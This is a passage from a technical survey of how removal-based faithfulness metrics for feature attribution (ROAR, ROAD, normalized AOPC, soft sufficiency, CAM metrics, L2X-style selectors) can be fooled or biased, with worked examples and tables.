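Retraining creates its own problem, because the new network can use the positions of the missing pixels as an extra cue. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) noted this problem, and *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) worked out how much the cue can distort the results.

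In one example, a classifier decides whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. A perfect explanation marks the object, and ROAR paints over it. The network retrained on the painted images then only has to check which side the paint is on, so its accuracy stays at 100% and the perfect explanation gets the worst possible score.

Rong and colleagues express this in terms of mutual information $I$, which measures how much one variable reveals about another. Let $C$ be the class, $M$ the mask of removed pixels and $x'$ the image after filling in the holes. Then

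$$I(x';C) = I(x';C\mid M) + I(M;C) - I(M;C\mid x')$$

The left-hand side limits the accuracy a retrained network can reach. The first term on the right is the information in the remaining pixels, which is what the test should measure. The second term is the information in the mask, and the third term offsets it if the mask is hard to detect in the filled-in image. In the left-or-right example, with the two sides equally likely and a plain background, the remaining pixels contribute 0 bits and the mask contributes 1 bit. If the fill is a solid colour, the mask is visible, so the offset is 0 and the total is 1 bit, which is enough to classify every image. If the fill is undetectable, the offset is 1 bit and the total is 0.

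The leak is large on real images. Rong and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 using the masks alone, without pixel values. With masks from one version of Integrated Gradients, the network reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network trained on the full images.

Rong and colleagues hide the mask by filling each missing pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours. The four direct neighbours each have a weight of 1/6, and the four diagonal ones each have a weight of 1/12. Where neighbouring pixels are also missing, the averages form a system of linear equations, which a computer can solve quickly. They add a little random noise to make the pattern harder to detect. They found that retraining no longer made much difference with this fill, so they dropped it. They call the test **ROAD** (RemOve And Debias).

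They ranked eight attribution methods under different test settings and computed the rank correlation between each pair of rankings, where 1 means the same order and 0 no relation:

| Settings compared | Average-colour fill | Interpolated fill |
|---|---|---|
| Most vs least important pixels first, with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 |
| Most vs least important pixels first, no retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 |
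| Retraining vs none, most important first | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| Retraining vs none, least important first | 0.09 | 0.94 |

ROAD took 33 seconds to evaluate one method, compared with 3,903 seconds for ROAR. The near-zero correlations in the middle column cast doubt on earlier benchmarks that used a fixed fill, because the ranking of methods depended on an arbitrary choice of removal order. The higher correlations in the last column are an improvement, but they don't rule out a bias shared by the tests.

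### A preference for blurry maps

*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) compared two ways of randomly removing pixels from photographs of birds, neither of which used any information about a model. One removed scattered pixels and the other removed a single rectangle of the same total area. With 90% of the area gone, retrained networks reached 62.0% accuracy on the scattered version and 5.3% on the rectangle. Because ROAR gives better scores for larger drops in accuracy, a method can do well just by ranking pixels in solid blocks.

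They then blurred the attribution maps of several methods before running the tests. Blurring uses neither the image nor the model, so it can't add information about how the model works. It still lowered the retrained accuracy, which counts as an improvement, in 76 of 81 comparisons under ROAR and 78 of 81 under ROAD, though some of the differences were small. Without blurring, the smoothness of the maps accounted for 82% to 95% of the variation in ROAR accuracy across methods, depending on the dataset and the amount removed.

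A blurred map may deserve its better score, because averaging noisy measurements often improves an estimate even though it discards information. A gradient map that varies sharply from pixel to pixel might rank regions more accurately after smoothing. This defence doesn't apply to the random rectangles, which contain nothing to denoise.

ROAD's fill may contribute to the problem. Neighbouring pixels in CIFAR-10 have a correlation of 0.89, so interpolation can nearly restore a scattered pixel but not the middle of a large block. The shape of the removed area may also explain part of the advantage that SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad showed in ROAR. Hooker and colleagues observed that these two methods tended to remove whole objects, while the others removed pixels all over the image.

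Song and colleagues also construct a case in which ROAR scores an explanation that ignores the model above a faithful one. Suppose an image has two pixels, each on or off at random, and the label always equals the first pixel. A faithful method marks whichever pixel the model relies on. If that is the second pixel, ROAR removes it, and the retrained network still predicts every label from the first, so the faithful method scores poorly. A method that always marks the first pixel gets a perfect score whichever model it is explaining, because removing that pixel reduces the retrained network to chance accuracy.

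### Training the model on masked inputs

In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) dispute how Hooker and colleagues frame the problem. They argue that, for a single trained model, the score undoubtedly fell because the evaluator replaced some features and this changed the model's output. Making the altered input familiar would have required different training data, which would have produced a different model.

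They also object to off-distribution inputs because people expect an attribution to reflect what the model learned from its data. On unfamiliar inputs, the output depends heavily on the random starting weights and other training settings. Their example is a language model that learns to classify single words as positive or negative. An evaluator removes a word by replacing it with a mask token that never appeared in training, so the model's output for that token is close to arbitrary. If one training run gives the mask token a 50% probability of being negative and another gives it 90%, a word that both models rate 95% negative has a comprehensiveness of 0.45 in the first case and 0.05 in the second.

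Their remedy is to train the model on masked inputs from the start. For every text in a training batch, they add a copy that keeps a random 5, 10, 20 or 50% of the tokens and has the same label. Across six text datasets, this lowered accuracy on normal inputs by an average of 0.7 points. It raised accuracy on inputs with randomly removed tokens by up to 22.9 points.

Training models with masking considerably changed the scores of their explanations. On BoolQ, a dataset of yes-or-no questions about a passage, the best explanations found by random search had an average comprehensiveness of 56 points for ordinary models and 32 for those trained with masking. Hase and colleagues explain that unfamiliar inputs make it easier to push a model's confidence towards 0 or 1, which inflates the scores.

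Some rankings changed too, including that of LIME and Anchors, which looks for a set of words that almost always preserves the prediction. On SNLI, where the model judges how two sentences relate, Anchors had better sufficiency for ordinary models (11.9 against 20.0, where lower is better), but LIME did better for models trained with masking (27.1 against 31.0).

This approach has two advantages over ROAR. It can test a single explanation of a single prediction, whereas ROAR can only score a method across a whole dataset. It also tests the model people use, provided the developer deploys the model trained with masking. For a model already in service, training a second one with masking raises the same objection as ROAR, because the tested model is not the one people use.

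Training with random masks may also fail to prepare a model for the masks that explanations produce. A text of 20 tokens has 184,756 subsets of ten, so random masking will rarely remove exactly the emotional words, as an explanation might. On a dataset of medical evidence, Hase and colleagues' strongest search method found fragments that made ordinary models about 21 points more confident than the full text did, compared with 20 points for models trained with masking. Either those fragments leave out real counterevidence, or the training did little to prepare the models for such fragments.

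*F-Fidelity* (2024) describes a variant that saves compute by fine-tuning an existing model on randomly masked inputs instead of training one from scratch. To test it, the paper adds increasing amounts of random noise to an explainer's output, which gives a series of explainers whose correct order is known. F-Fidelity recovered this order better than earlier metrics on images, time series and text. The test is a sensible minimum requirement, but it relies on the original explainer being reasonably faithful, since adding noise to a useless ranking wouldn't make it worse. Recognising noise is also easier than choosing between two methods that make different, systematic errors.

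### Changing the replacement value

Most evaluators test a fixed model and must pick a fill for the removed pixels, a choice that can change which method ranks first. Rong and colleagues compared Integrated Gradients with three variants that average over noisy copies of the image, removing the most important pixels first and retraining the model each time. The SmoothGrad variant came last of the four when the fill was the average colour but first when it was interpolated, while the VarGrad variant fell from second place to last.

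Fills differ in how much information they remove. *Interpretable Representations in Explainable AI* (2020) compared eight ways of colouring over image patches. Filling each patch with its own average colour changed the model's predictions less than filling every patch with the same colour, whichever colour was used. The difference grew as the patches became smaller, because a small patch is often nearly uniform, so filling it with its average colour barely changes it. A fill that blends in can therefore make a feature look unimportant by leaving most of its information in place.

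A realistic fill can also introduce new evidence. Hase and colleagues tested five ways of removing words from texts and measured how well ordinary models still predicted the original label:

- replacing words with a mask token
- telling the network to ignore those positions
- deleting the words and closing the gap
- replacing their internal representations with zeros
- averaging the predictions over words that a language model proposes for the gap

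The first two worked best. The last one produces the most natural text, but its accuracy was regularly more than ten points below the best method's. One possible reason is that a language model asked to complete "The film was ___" may well choose a word with the opposite sentiment. After training with masking, the differences between the retested methods almost disappeared.

Replacing removed pixels with realistic content doesn't rule out strange reactions from the model either. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) used inpainting, which reconstructs missing pixels from their surroundings, to avoid visible artefacts. Removing the pixels that Integrated Gradients ranked highest made the score drop fastest at first, but later removals had little further effect. The paper links this pattern to adversarial examples, small changes that fool a network, and notes that occlusion did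 not encounter them.

The problem persists in recent work, including the 2026 experiments with generated portraits. In *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026) compared the explanations of two brain-tumour classifiers using three removal tests. One classifier's explanations scored better on insertion (0.78 against 0.73), the other's scored better on deletion (0.36 against 0.41, where lower is better), and both scored 0.57 on a test that removes whole regions. The differences are about as large as the variation between groups of patients. Akter and colleagues did not vary the fill on its own, but they advise treating every such score as conditional on the fill, the regions and the removal order.

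Some of this sensitivity is legitimate, because different fills make different comparisons. Suppose half of all loan applicants have a short credit history and a tenth have a delinquency. Setting each factor to zero lowers our applicant's score by 4 for the credit history and 3 for the delinquency. Setting each to its average lowers the score by 2 and 2.7, so the delinquency now ranks first. The zero fill compares the applicant with someone who has a clean record, while the average fill compares them with the typical applicant. The two rankings would differ even if the model handled both inputs perfectly. The average fill also creates a file with half a short credit history, which the model has never seen, so changing the fill can change both what is being compared and how reliable the result is.

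### Making training part of the definition

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* makes familiarity with the altered inputs part of its definition of faithfulness, alongside accurate prediction of their effects. The paper calls the accurate prediction **agreement**. With $\hat{\Delta}$ for the predicted change in score, $\Delta$ for the observed change and $\xi$ for the tolerance, it requires

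$$|\Delta - \hat{\Delta}| \le \xi$$

**Validity** means that the model's training included the altered inputs, or explicitly prepared the model for them.

An attribution can meet one requirement without the other. A vector that perfectly predicts how an ordinary image classifier reacts to black squares has agreement but lacks validity. In the loan example, setting a factor to zero is probably valid, because many real applicants have no delinquency or no recent inquiries. But the one-at-a-time vector overstates the joint effect of credit history and utilisation by 4 points, so it lacks agreement at any tolerance below that.

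The paper applies the definition to Steerling-8B, a language model trained to reconstruct randomly masked tokens. The share of masked tokens varies from none to all, so the training data includes many inputs with missing words. A token's attribution is the drop in the output's score when that token is masked. This is a form of occlusion, so the attributions automatically agree with removal tests on single tokens. They may not agree when several tokens are removed at once, because training with masks doesn't eliminate interactions between tokens.

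Building a model this way lowers its performance. On average, Steerling-8B scores within about 10% of similar-sized open models on benchmarks, though those models used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of masking, because Steerling-8B also has to route its predictions through concepts that people can understand. The 0.7-point loss that Hase and colleagues found is a more direct estimate, but it comes from much smaller models that only classify text.

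Standard language models don't have such training. They learn to predict the next token from intact text, so a test that masks some of their input fails the validity requirement whatever score it produces. The explanation may still be right, but the test can't establish its faithfulness in this sense. Fine-tuning is allowed but gives weaker guarantees, according to the paper. It also doesn't help a lender explain last year's refusals, because those decisions came from the old model.

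A more modest option for a fixed model is to compare each removal with a random one of the same size. D'Amicantonio and Bondarev (2026), in *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector*, use this control for systems that flag unusual events in video. They represent each video as a network of agents, actions and outcomes, delete some of these elements and generate the detector's input from the rest. Deleting the chains that lead to outcomes changed the scores of all six detectors far more than deleting the same number of random elements, although both altered the input by about the same amount. The difference is therefore unlikely to be explained only by the detectors' unfamiliarity with the altered inputs.

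Comparing a ranking with random removal is useful only if random removal leaves the model some accuracy to lose. On ImageNet, randomly removing 90% of the pixels had already reduced the original network's accuracy to 0.5%, so no ranking could do noticeably more damage. For images, the random control should also remove pixels in the same shape as the explanation does, because removing scattered pixels and removing a rectangle gave results 57 points apart in the bird photographs.

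## What can raise a score without making the explanation more faithful?

The random rectangles in the bird photographs disrupted the model's predictions far more than random scattered pixels did, although neither choice used information about the model. Scores can also rise because of the model being explained or how much of the input an attribution covers, or because a metric doesn't penalise an explanation that highlights everything.

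### Some models allow higher scores than others

Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Normalized AOPC*, show the first effect with two linear models of four features:

$$f_1 = 0.2x_1 + 0.3x_2 + 0.1x_3 + 0.4x_4$$

$$f_2 = 0.1x_2 + 0.7x_3 + 0.2x_4$$

When every feature is 1, both models output 1, and the coefficients are the correct attributions. Removing the features of $f_1$ in order of attribution lowers its output by 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and finally 1, so its average comprehensiveness is 0.75. For $f_2$ the drops are 0.7, 0.9, 1 and 1, which average 0.90. Both explanations are correct, but the second scores higher because $f_2$ relies mostly on one feature.

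Interactions also change the attainable scores. Edin and colleagues compare $f_3$, which adds 0.7 if $x_1$ or $x_2$ is present and 0.3 if $x_3$ or $x_4$ is present, with $f_4$, which adds the same amounts only if both features in a pair are present. They tried every removal order to find the lowest and highest possible averages. The last two columns give the scores of the Shapley values. For the linear models, these values are the coefficients.

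| Model | Lowest possible | Highest possible | Shapley, raw | Shapley, normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $f_1$ (spread out) | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1 |
| $f_2$ (concentrated) | 0.35 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1 |
| $f_3$ ("or") | 0.325 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 1 |
| $f_4$ ("and") | 0.65 | 0.925 | 0.85 | 0.73 |

An explanation of $f_3$ can't score above 0.60, while even the worst possible explanation of $f_4$ scores 0.65.

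*Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (Carton, Rathore and Tan, 2020) proposed an earlier repair. One of the paper's models, trained to detect personal attacks in Wikipedia comments, predicted "no attack" for an empty text, so an empty rationale looked perfectly sufficient for a harmless comment. To account for this, the paper divided each drop by the drop from deleting the whole text. This doesn't help with the four toy models, because they all fall from 1 to 0 when every feature is deleted, so the divisor is 1.

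**Normalized AOPC** uses the attainable range instead:

$$\text{NAOPC} = \frac{\text{AOPC} - \text{AOPC}_{\min}}{\text{AOPC}_{\max} - \text{AOPC}_{\min}}$$

In the loan example, the AOPC over all four removals was 5.5 for the Shapley order and 4.9 for the one-at-a-time order. That difference of 0.6 is half the range of the 24 possible orders, which runs from 4.8 to 6.0. The scores normalised to that range are 0.58 and 0.08, so the one-at-a-time order is close to the worst.

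Finding the limits takes the most computation. Edin and colleagues searched every removal order for texts of up to 12 words, and a 12-word text has about 479 million orders. The score after each removal depends only on which words are gone, so a search over subsets would need only 4,096 model runs for such a text. For longer texts they used beam search, which builds an order one word at a time, keeps the $B$ best partial orders at each step, and extends each by every remaining word. They ran it once for the upper limit and once for the lower, and doubled $B$ until the limits stopped changing.

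A beam that is too small misses the extreme orders, which makes the range look narrower than it is. A beam of 5 was enough for most of the datasets tested, but the news dataset AG-News needed 1,000. With a beam of 5, a text of 512 tokens took about ten minutes on one data-centre GPU.

Trained language models differ as much as the toy ones. On short Yelp reviews, the highest possible AOPC was around 0.3 for one model and 0.8 for another, so a score of 0.25 would be nearly perfect for the first and poor for the second. Edin and colleagues also ranked models by the scores of their explanations, before and after normalising. Across five datasets of longer texts, the correlation between the two rankings ranged from 0.25 to 0.93 for comprehensiveness and from 0.43 to 1 for sufficiency.

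Rankings of attribution methods within one model changed much less, with correlations of 0.81 to 0.99. Normalising can't change the ranking for a single input, because it applies the same linear rescaling to every method's score. It can change rankings based on averages over many inputs, since it gives more weight to inputs with a narrow range. Someone comparing methods on one model can usually skip the extra computation.

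Edin and colleagues found eleven studies that compare raw scores across models. In one of them, Hase and colleagues found a gap in comprehensiveness between ordinary models and models trained with masking, but that gap alone doesn't show that either set of explanations is less faithful.

Normalising fixes the comparison between the two linear models, but it only partly fixes the problem with interactions. The Shapley values of $f_3$ and $f_4$ are identical (0.35, 0.35, 0.15 and 0.15), but their normalised comprehensiveness is perfect for $f_3$ and 0.73 for $f_4$. As with H and U in the loan example, the best order for $f_4$ separates the members of each pair, but they have equal attributions, so ranking by attribution keeps them together. On normalised sufficiency, the same values do better for $f_4$, with a perfect 0 compared with 0.27 for $f_3$.

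Even after normalisation, the best attribution method's comprehensiveness on longer Yelp reviews was 0.75 for one model and 0.44 for another. Edin and colleagues suspect that the second model violates the methods' assumptions, such as independence between features. The toy models suggest that strong interactions may also prevent any explanation that gives each word a single number from reaching the top of the scale.

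### Dense attributions change more of the input

A removal test that uses only the ranking ignores the attribution values. In *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*, Zhao and Aletras (2023) proposed using these values to determine how much of each word to mask. With attributions scaled between 0 and 1, **soft sufficiency** keeps each element of a word's internal vector with a probability equal to the word's attribution. **Soft comprehensiveness** removes each element with that probability. For both scores, higher is better.

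Soft comprehensiveness gave a real attribution a better score than a random one for the same text 52.9% of the time, compared with 39.4% for ordinary comprehensiveness. Soft sufficiency did so 46.2% of the time, compared with 34.9% for ordinary sufficiency. Ignoring ties, chance would give 50%.

*ReAGent* (2024) applied the soft metrics to language models that generate text. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, then found that these metrics favor dense attributions, which give high values to many words. In their version, the test keeps or blanks whole words, so the expected number of words kept is the sum of the attributions. A dense attribution therefore keeps more of the text in the sufficiency test and removes more of it in the comprehensiveness test, both of which tend to raise its score.

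The extreme case is an attribution of 1 for every word. The sufficiency test then keeps the whole text, so the score is perfect. The comprehensiveness test blanks the whole text, so the score is the full effect of blanking every word. This attribution would do well on both metrics without distinguishing between words.

Huang and Chan's correction compares methods at the same expected rate of retention, $\pi$. It raises every attribution $s_i$ to a power $\alpha$, chosen separately for each attribution vector so that the average over the $m$ words comes out right:

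$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi$$

If one method gives two words attributions of 0.8 and 0.2, and another gives them 0.64 and 0.04, the first keeps 1 word on average and the second keeps 0.68. The second method's attributions are the squares of the first's, so after the correction both methods get the same score at every rate. An attribution of 0.9 for every word becomes $\pi$ for every word, which is the same as masking at random. Huang and Chan repeat the test at 19 rates from 0.05 to 0.95 and report the area under the resulting curve.

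They show the effect on IMDb film reviews with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The uncorrected and corrected scores are on different scales, so only the order within each column can be compared.

| Method | Words kept | Soft sufficiency, uncorrected | Soft sufficiency, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-ELLM | 62 | **0.138** | 0.590 |
| Random | 80 | 0.132 | 0.551 |
| Integrated Gradients | 18 | 0.089 | 0.585 |
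| DeepLIFT | 20 | 0.087 | 0.574 |
| Plain gradient | 21 | 0.087 | 0.568 |
| Input × gradient | 19 | 0.086 | 0.570 |
| Attention | 17 | 0.052 | **0.603** |
| Value Zeroing | 8 | 0.032 | 0.592 |

Grad-ELLM is Huang and Chan's own method, which combines gradients with the model's attention weights. Value Zeroing blanks the internal representation of one word at a time. The correction moved random numbers from second place to last, and moved the two methods that kept the fewest words from the bottom to the top two places.

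Huang and Chan make this before-and-after comparison only for Llama, but they also give corrected scores for a Mistral model. Averaged over five datasets, random attributions had the lowest corrected sufficiency on both models, as they should. But they did not have the lowest corrected comprehensiveness on either model. On Mistral, they averaged 0.499, ahead of the plain gradient (0.490) and input × gradient (0.493), and on one sentiment dataset they beat all eight real methods. On Llama, they beat attention, Value Zeroing and ReAGent.

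Grad-ELLM has the best average comprehensiveness on both models, but its lead on Llama depends on BoolQ, a dataset of yes-or-no questions. The Llama scores on BoolQ run from about 1.6 to 2.4, so masking some of the words changed the output more than blanking all of them. The metric divides by the effect of blanking everything, so it gives very large values when that effect is small. Without BoolQ, Value Zeroing and attention lead with 0.57, and Grad-ELLM is fourth with 0.55. Huang and Chan also chose how many layers Grad-ELLM uses by its scores on these same metrics, separately for each dataset and model, which gave it an advantage the other methods didn't have.

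### An explanation that highlights everything

Two common metrics for class activation mapping (CAM) have a similar but simpler problem. CAM is a family of methods that explain an image classifier by combining the outputs of one of its layers into a heatmap. Both metrics multiply the image by the heatmap, pixel by pixel, which darkens regions where the heatmap has low values. **Average Drop** is the average percentage fall in the model's confidence when it receives the darkened image. **Average Increase** is the percentage of images for which the confidence rises.

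Poppi, Cornia and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting The Evaluation of Class Activation Mapping for Explainability*, built a deliberately useless method called **Fake-CAM** to test these metrics. Its map is 1 everywhere except for the top-left pixel, which is 0. They scored it on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. These are the results for a network called VGG-16:

| Method | Average Drop (lower is better) | Average Increase (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
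|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake-CAM | **0.15** | **45.5** | 32.9 | 35.7 |
| Grad-CAM | 66.4 | 5.9 | 11.1 | 19.6 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 32.9 | 20.1 | **8.8** | 36.6 |
| Score-CAM | 26.1 | 24.8 | 9.5 | **47.0** |

Fake-CAM had the best Average Drop on all six networks that Poppi and colleagues tested, and the best Average Increase on four of them.

Average Drop is a kind of sufficiency test, since it measures whether the highlighted part of the image supports the prediction. Unlike ERASER's version, it doesn't limit how much an explanation can highlight. In ERASER, the evaluator fixes how many words a rationale may contain, and without that limit the best strategy would be to select the whole text. Average Increase has a further weakness, because it counts how often the confidence rises and ignores by how much. An explanation that highlights everything except one corner pixel moves the confidence slightly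 up or down, so it scores close to 50%.

Fake-CAM scored poorly on deletion curves for all six networks. These curves depend on the order of the pixels, and a map with the same value nearly everywhere barely orders them. On insertion curves, Fake-CAM came last on five of the six networks, but on VGG-16 it beat Grad-CAM and two other real methods.

Poppi and colleagues added two more measures. **Complexity** is the average value of the map, where lower is better, and Fake-CAM gets the worst score, 100%. **Coherency** is the correlation between the map and a second map that the method produces for the darkened image. Fake-CAM gets a perfect 100% because its map doesn't depend on the image. Their combined score, **ADCC**, is the harmonic mean of coherency, one minus complexity and one minus Average Drop. A harmonic mean is close to zero whenever any of its parts is, so Fake-CAM scores 0.01 out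 of 100, while real methods score between 46 and 82.

The repair lasted until someone designed a map to get around it. Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, tested HalfCAM, which gives every pixel a value of 0.5 except for one pixel at 0 and another at 1. Multiplying by this map only makes the picture darker, and a classifier can often still recognise it. The complexity is 50%, and the coherency is perfect for the same reason as before. If the darker picture cost no confidence at all, ADCC would be

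$$\frac{3}{\frac{1}{1} + \frac{1}{0.5} + \frac{1}{1}} = 0.75$$

which is within the range of 70 to 77 (out of 100) that Poppi and colleagues report for real methods on the network ResNet-18. On 1,000 ImageNet images and four networks, Domeniconi and colleagues found that HalfCAM's ADCC was indeed comparable with those of real methods.

They replace Average Drop with ROAD, the removal test that fills missing pixels from their neighbours. Their version of ROAD measures how much more confident the model stays when the least important pixels are removed first than when the most important ones are. For a constant map the two orders are arbitrary, so the difference is small. The new combination, ARCC, gave low scores to HalfCAM and the other trivial maps they tried, as did ROAD alone. ROAD depends only on the ranking of the pixels, so stretching the values of one Grad-CAM++ map until nearly everything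 looked important left its ROAD score at 0.71, while its ARCC score fell from 0.83 to 0.63.

The added measures have their own weaknesses. Complexity favours a small map even when the model uses the whole scene, so a method could improve its ARCC by leaving out pixels that matter a little. Coherency favours any method that ignores its input. The weak metrics also remain in use, even among researchers who know about the problem. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) describes Fake-CAM's near-perfect scores and calls for better evaluation, but still relies mainly on ADCC, Average Increase and a deletion measure.

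### Scoring trivial explanations alongside real ones

Evaluators can expose all these failures by also scoring an explanation that can't be informative. In *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods for Computer Vision*, Stassin, Englebert and colleagues ran 14 metrics on nine real methods and three dummies: random values, an edge filter and a fixed bright spot in the centre of the image. None of the faithfulness metrics consistently ranked all three dummies low across the networks and datasets. One metric ranked the bright spot best on one dataset and worst on another.

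The score a dummy explanation should get depends on what the metric is meant to measure. The bright spot correctly got the best scores on two stability metrics, since it never changes. Random values did well on a test of whether explanations change after someone scrambles the model's weights, because they change every time regardless. Sarpong and Commey recommend reporting such a scrambling test with at least one faithfulness metric and one stability metric. An evaluator who follows that advice should first fix the explainer's random seed.

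A control is most useful when it matches the real explanation in everything except its information about the prediction. A random ranking is enough for a test that removes a fixed number of words. For soft masking, shuffling the method's own values among the words keeps the density the same. For images, a map that the same method produced for a different picture keeps the values and the blocky or scattered shape, though it will be partly right if most objects are in the centre. A constant map is easy to add and would have exposed the problem with Average Drop immediately.

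Subtracting the control's score doesn't make different models comparable. A random removal order averages 0.625 on both of the linear models above, so the correct attributions beat it by 0.125 for $f_1$ and by 0.275 for $f_2$. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) shows the same problem in pruned image classifiers. After the pruned models were trained to imitate a larger model's outputs, their explanations' insertion scores beat those of random maps by more than the original model's did. Dividing the insertion score by the model's confidence on the intact image gave the opposite result.

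If a real method fails to beat its control, either the method or the metric may be at fault. *Reliable Evaluation of Attribution Maps in CNNs* (2024) treats such failures as evidence against the metric and reports that only its own metric passed every check, though the same researchers designed both the metric and the checks. Beating the control is also weak evidence of faithfulness, because it only rules out explanations as uninformative as the control. An explainer trained to optimize the metric will easily beat random maps, and so will a selector that encodes the answer in its choice of features.

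## Are methods that select features more faithful than methods that score them?

Selection methods, which output a rationale without scoring the features, tend to do well on sufficiency because they optimise something close to it. But a trained selector can also do well by **encoding**, where its choice of features conveys the prediction and the features' values hardly matter. When evaluators rule out encoding, selection methods are still better at finding short subsets that preserve a prediction, but they aren't more faithful in general.

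### How selection methods work

L2X, which Chen, Song and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Learning to Explain*, trains two networks together. A selector reads the input and picks $k$ features, where the user sets $k$. A predictor receives the input with all other features set to zero and tries to reproduce the explained model's output. Training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_x\Bigl[\sum_y P_m(y\mid x)\,\log g(y\mid \tilde{x}_S)\Bigr]$$

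Here $P_m$ is the explained model's probability for class $y$, $g$ is the predictor's, and $\tilde{x}_S$ is the input with all features outside the selected set $S$ zeroed. The aim is to find the $k$ features that carry the most information about the model's output. For each explanation, a trained L2X needs one pass through the selector, whereas LIME and KernelSHAP run the explained model thousands of times.

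*INVASE* (Yoon, Jordon and van der Schaar, 2019) lets the number of selected features vary between inputs, so an easy input can have a shorter rationale than a hard one. According to *Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021), the selector gives each feature its own probability of being kept, and the training objective subtracts a penalty for every feature kept.

Sufficient input subsets, from Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *What made you do this?*, need no trained selector. The method searches separately for each input:

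1. Replace the feature whose removal lowers the model score least with its average value. Repeat until no features are left.
2. Restore the features in reverse order until the score reaches a chosen threshold. This is like following an insertion curve to the point where it crosses the threshold.
3. Set those features aside and repeat the search on the others, until what remains can't reach the threshold.

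For a text of 200 words, the first step takes 20,100 model runs.

The loan applicant from the earlier example has a score of 9.5, with a refusal threshold of 6 and a reference of zero for every factor. The search removes the inquiries first, which leaves 7, then the delinquency, which leaves 4, and finally the short credit history and the high utilisation. Restoring them in reverse order gives scores of 0, 4 and 7. Only 7 is above the threshold, so the sufficient subset is credit history, utilisation and delinquency. The three factors with the highest Shapley values are the delinquency, the inquiries and one of the other two. Together they score only 5.5, which is too low for a refusal.

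The subset leaves out the inquiries even though they add 2.5 points. Credit history, utilisation and inquiries would also have been enough, with a score of 6.5. Features left out of a sufficient subset can therefore still influence the score.

### How they compare with attribution methods

Chen and colleagues compared L2X with LIME, KernelSHAP, DeepLIFT and two gradient methods on four synthetic tasks. They trained a network on each task and checked how highly each method ranked the features that determine the label.

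| Task | What determines the label | Which methods did best |
|---|---|---|
| XOR | The product of two features | L2X, KernelSHAP and DeepLIFT |
| Orange skin | The sum of four squared features | All near-perfect, L2X and LIME most consistent |
| Nonlinear additive | Separate functions of four features, added up | L2X |
| Switch | One feature decides which four others matter | L2X |

The measure was the median rank of the relevant features for each input. In the switch task, this can hide a method's failure to identify the switch. With five relevant features, the best possible median rank is 3, and a method that ranks the other four first and the switch last also gets 3.

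For real data, Chen and colleagues introduced **post-hoc accuracy**, the share of inputs for which the explained model gives the same label from the selected features alone as from the full input. L2X's post-hoc accuracy was 90.8% with ten words from each film review, 84.9% with one sentence per review and a different model, and 95.8% with 4 of 49 patches from images of handwritten 3s and 8s. These figures cover only L2X, so they don't show that it beats LIME or Shapley values on this measure. All three tasks have two classes, so an empty rationale would already score about 50%.

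Carter and colleagues directly compared the two kinds of method on a network that predicts how a beer reviewer rated the aroma. When LIME and Integrated Gradients were limited to the same number of words as the sufficient subset, the score often fell far short of the threshold. When they were allowed enough words to reach it, their rationales became much longer. The same happens in the loan example, where a rationale built from Shapley values needs all four factors to get above 6.

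This comparison favours the method that searches for exactly what the test measures. In another test, on 422 networks that predict whether a protein binds to a piece of DNA, sufficient subsets matched the known binding patterns better than the other methods' rationales did. That is evidence of faithfulness only if the networks had learned those patterns, which Carter and colleagues infer from the networks' accuracy.

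They also found that subsets sufficient for one model were usually insufficient for another model trained on the same task. This suggests the subsets reflect the particular model as well as the data. But two models may also react differently to inputs with most features masked, and this test can't separate the two explanations.

### When the choice of features gives away the answer

A selector could explain a classifier of cat and dog photographs by keeping only pixel 1 whenever the classifier predicts "cat" and only pixel 2 whenever it predicts "dog". Both pixels are in a corner and always black. A predictor trained alongside this selector soon learns to output "cat" when pixel 1 is kept and "dog" when pixel 2 is kept. It reproduces every prediction, so the selector and predictor get the best possible value of L2X's objective, although neither pixel's value contains any information about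 the animal.

Jethani and colleagues prove that such codes are optimal for jointly trained selectors when the training objective penalizes each selected feature. If the input fully determines the label and there are at least as many features as classes, the best solution keeps at most one feature per input. When the label is uncertain, the code can also convey a probability. An image of 784 pixels has 306,936 possible pairs of pixels, enough to specify a probability precisely.

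L2X's stated aim doesn't prevent this. Covert and colleagues point out that the objective measures information in the selected features only if the predictor gives the true probability of the output given those features' values. Joint training lets the predictor also use information about which features were selected. *Explainability as statistical inference* (2022) describes the objective as a lower bound on the likelihood of the selector and predictor together, and that likelihood rises whether the information comes from the features' values or from the choice of features.

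Trained selectors find these codes. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, Jethani and colleagues trained an L2X selector and predictor that identified 96.0% of digits from one pixel per image. In *A Comprehensive and Reliable Feature Attribution Method*, Qin, Amariucai and colleagues (2023) report that VIBI, another jointly trained method, reached 72% accuracy from a single pixel in an irrelevant area.

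A selector can also hide a feature that determines which others matter. Jethani and colleagues give the example of predicting whether patients with chest pain will die. Troponin, a blood marker of heart injury, indicates whether heart imaging or a chest X-ray is more informative. The selector can use the troponin value to choose the relevant scan, then keep only that scan. The predictor can then infer the troponin result from which scan it received, even though the explanation leaves troponin out. On three synthetic datasets where one feature determines which others matter, L2X selected that feature for 24%, 31% and 62% of inputs, and INVASE for 41%, 47% and 38%.

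### Judging selections with a separate evaluator

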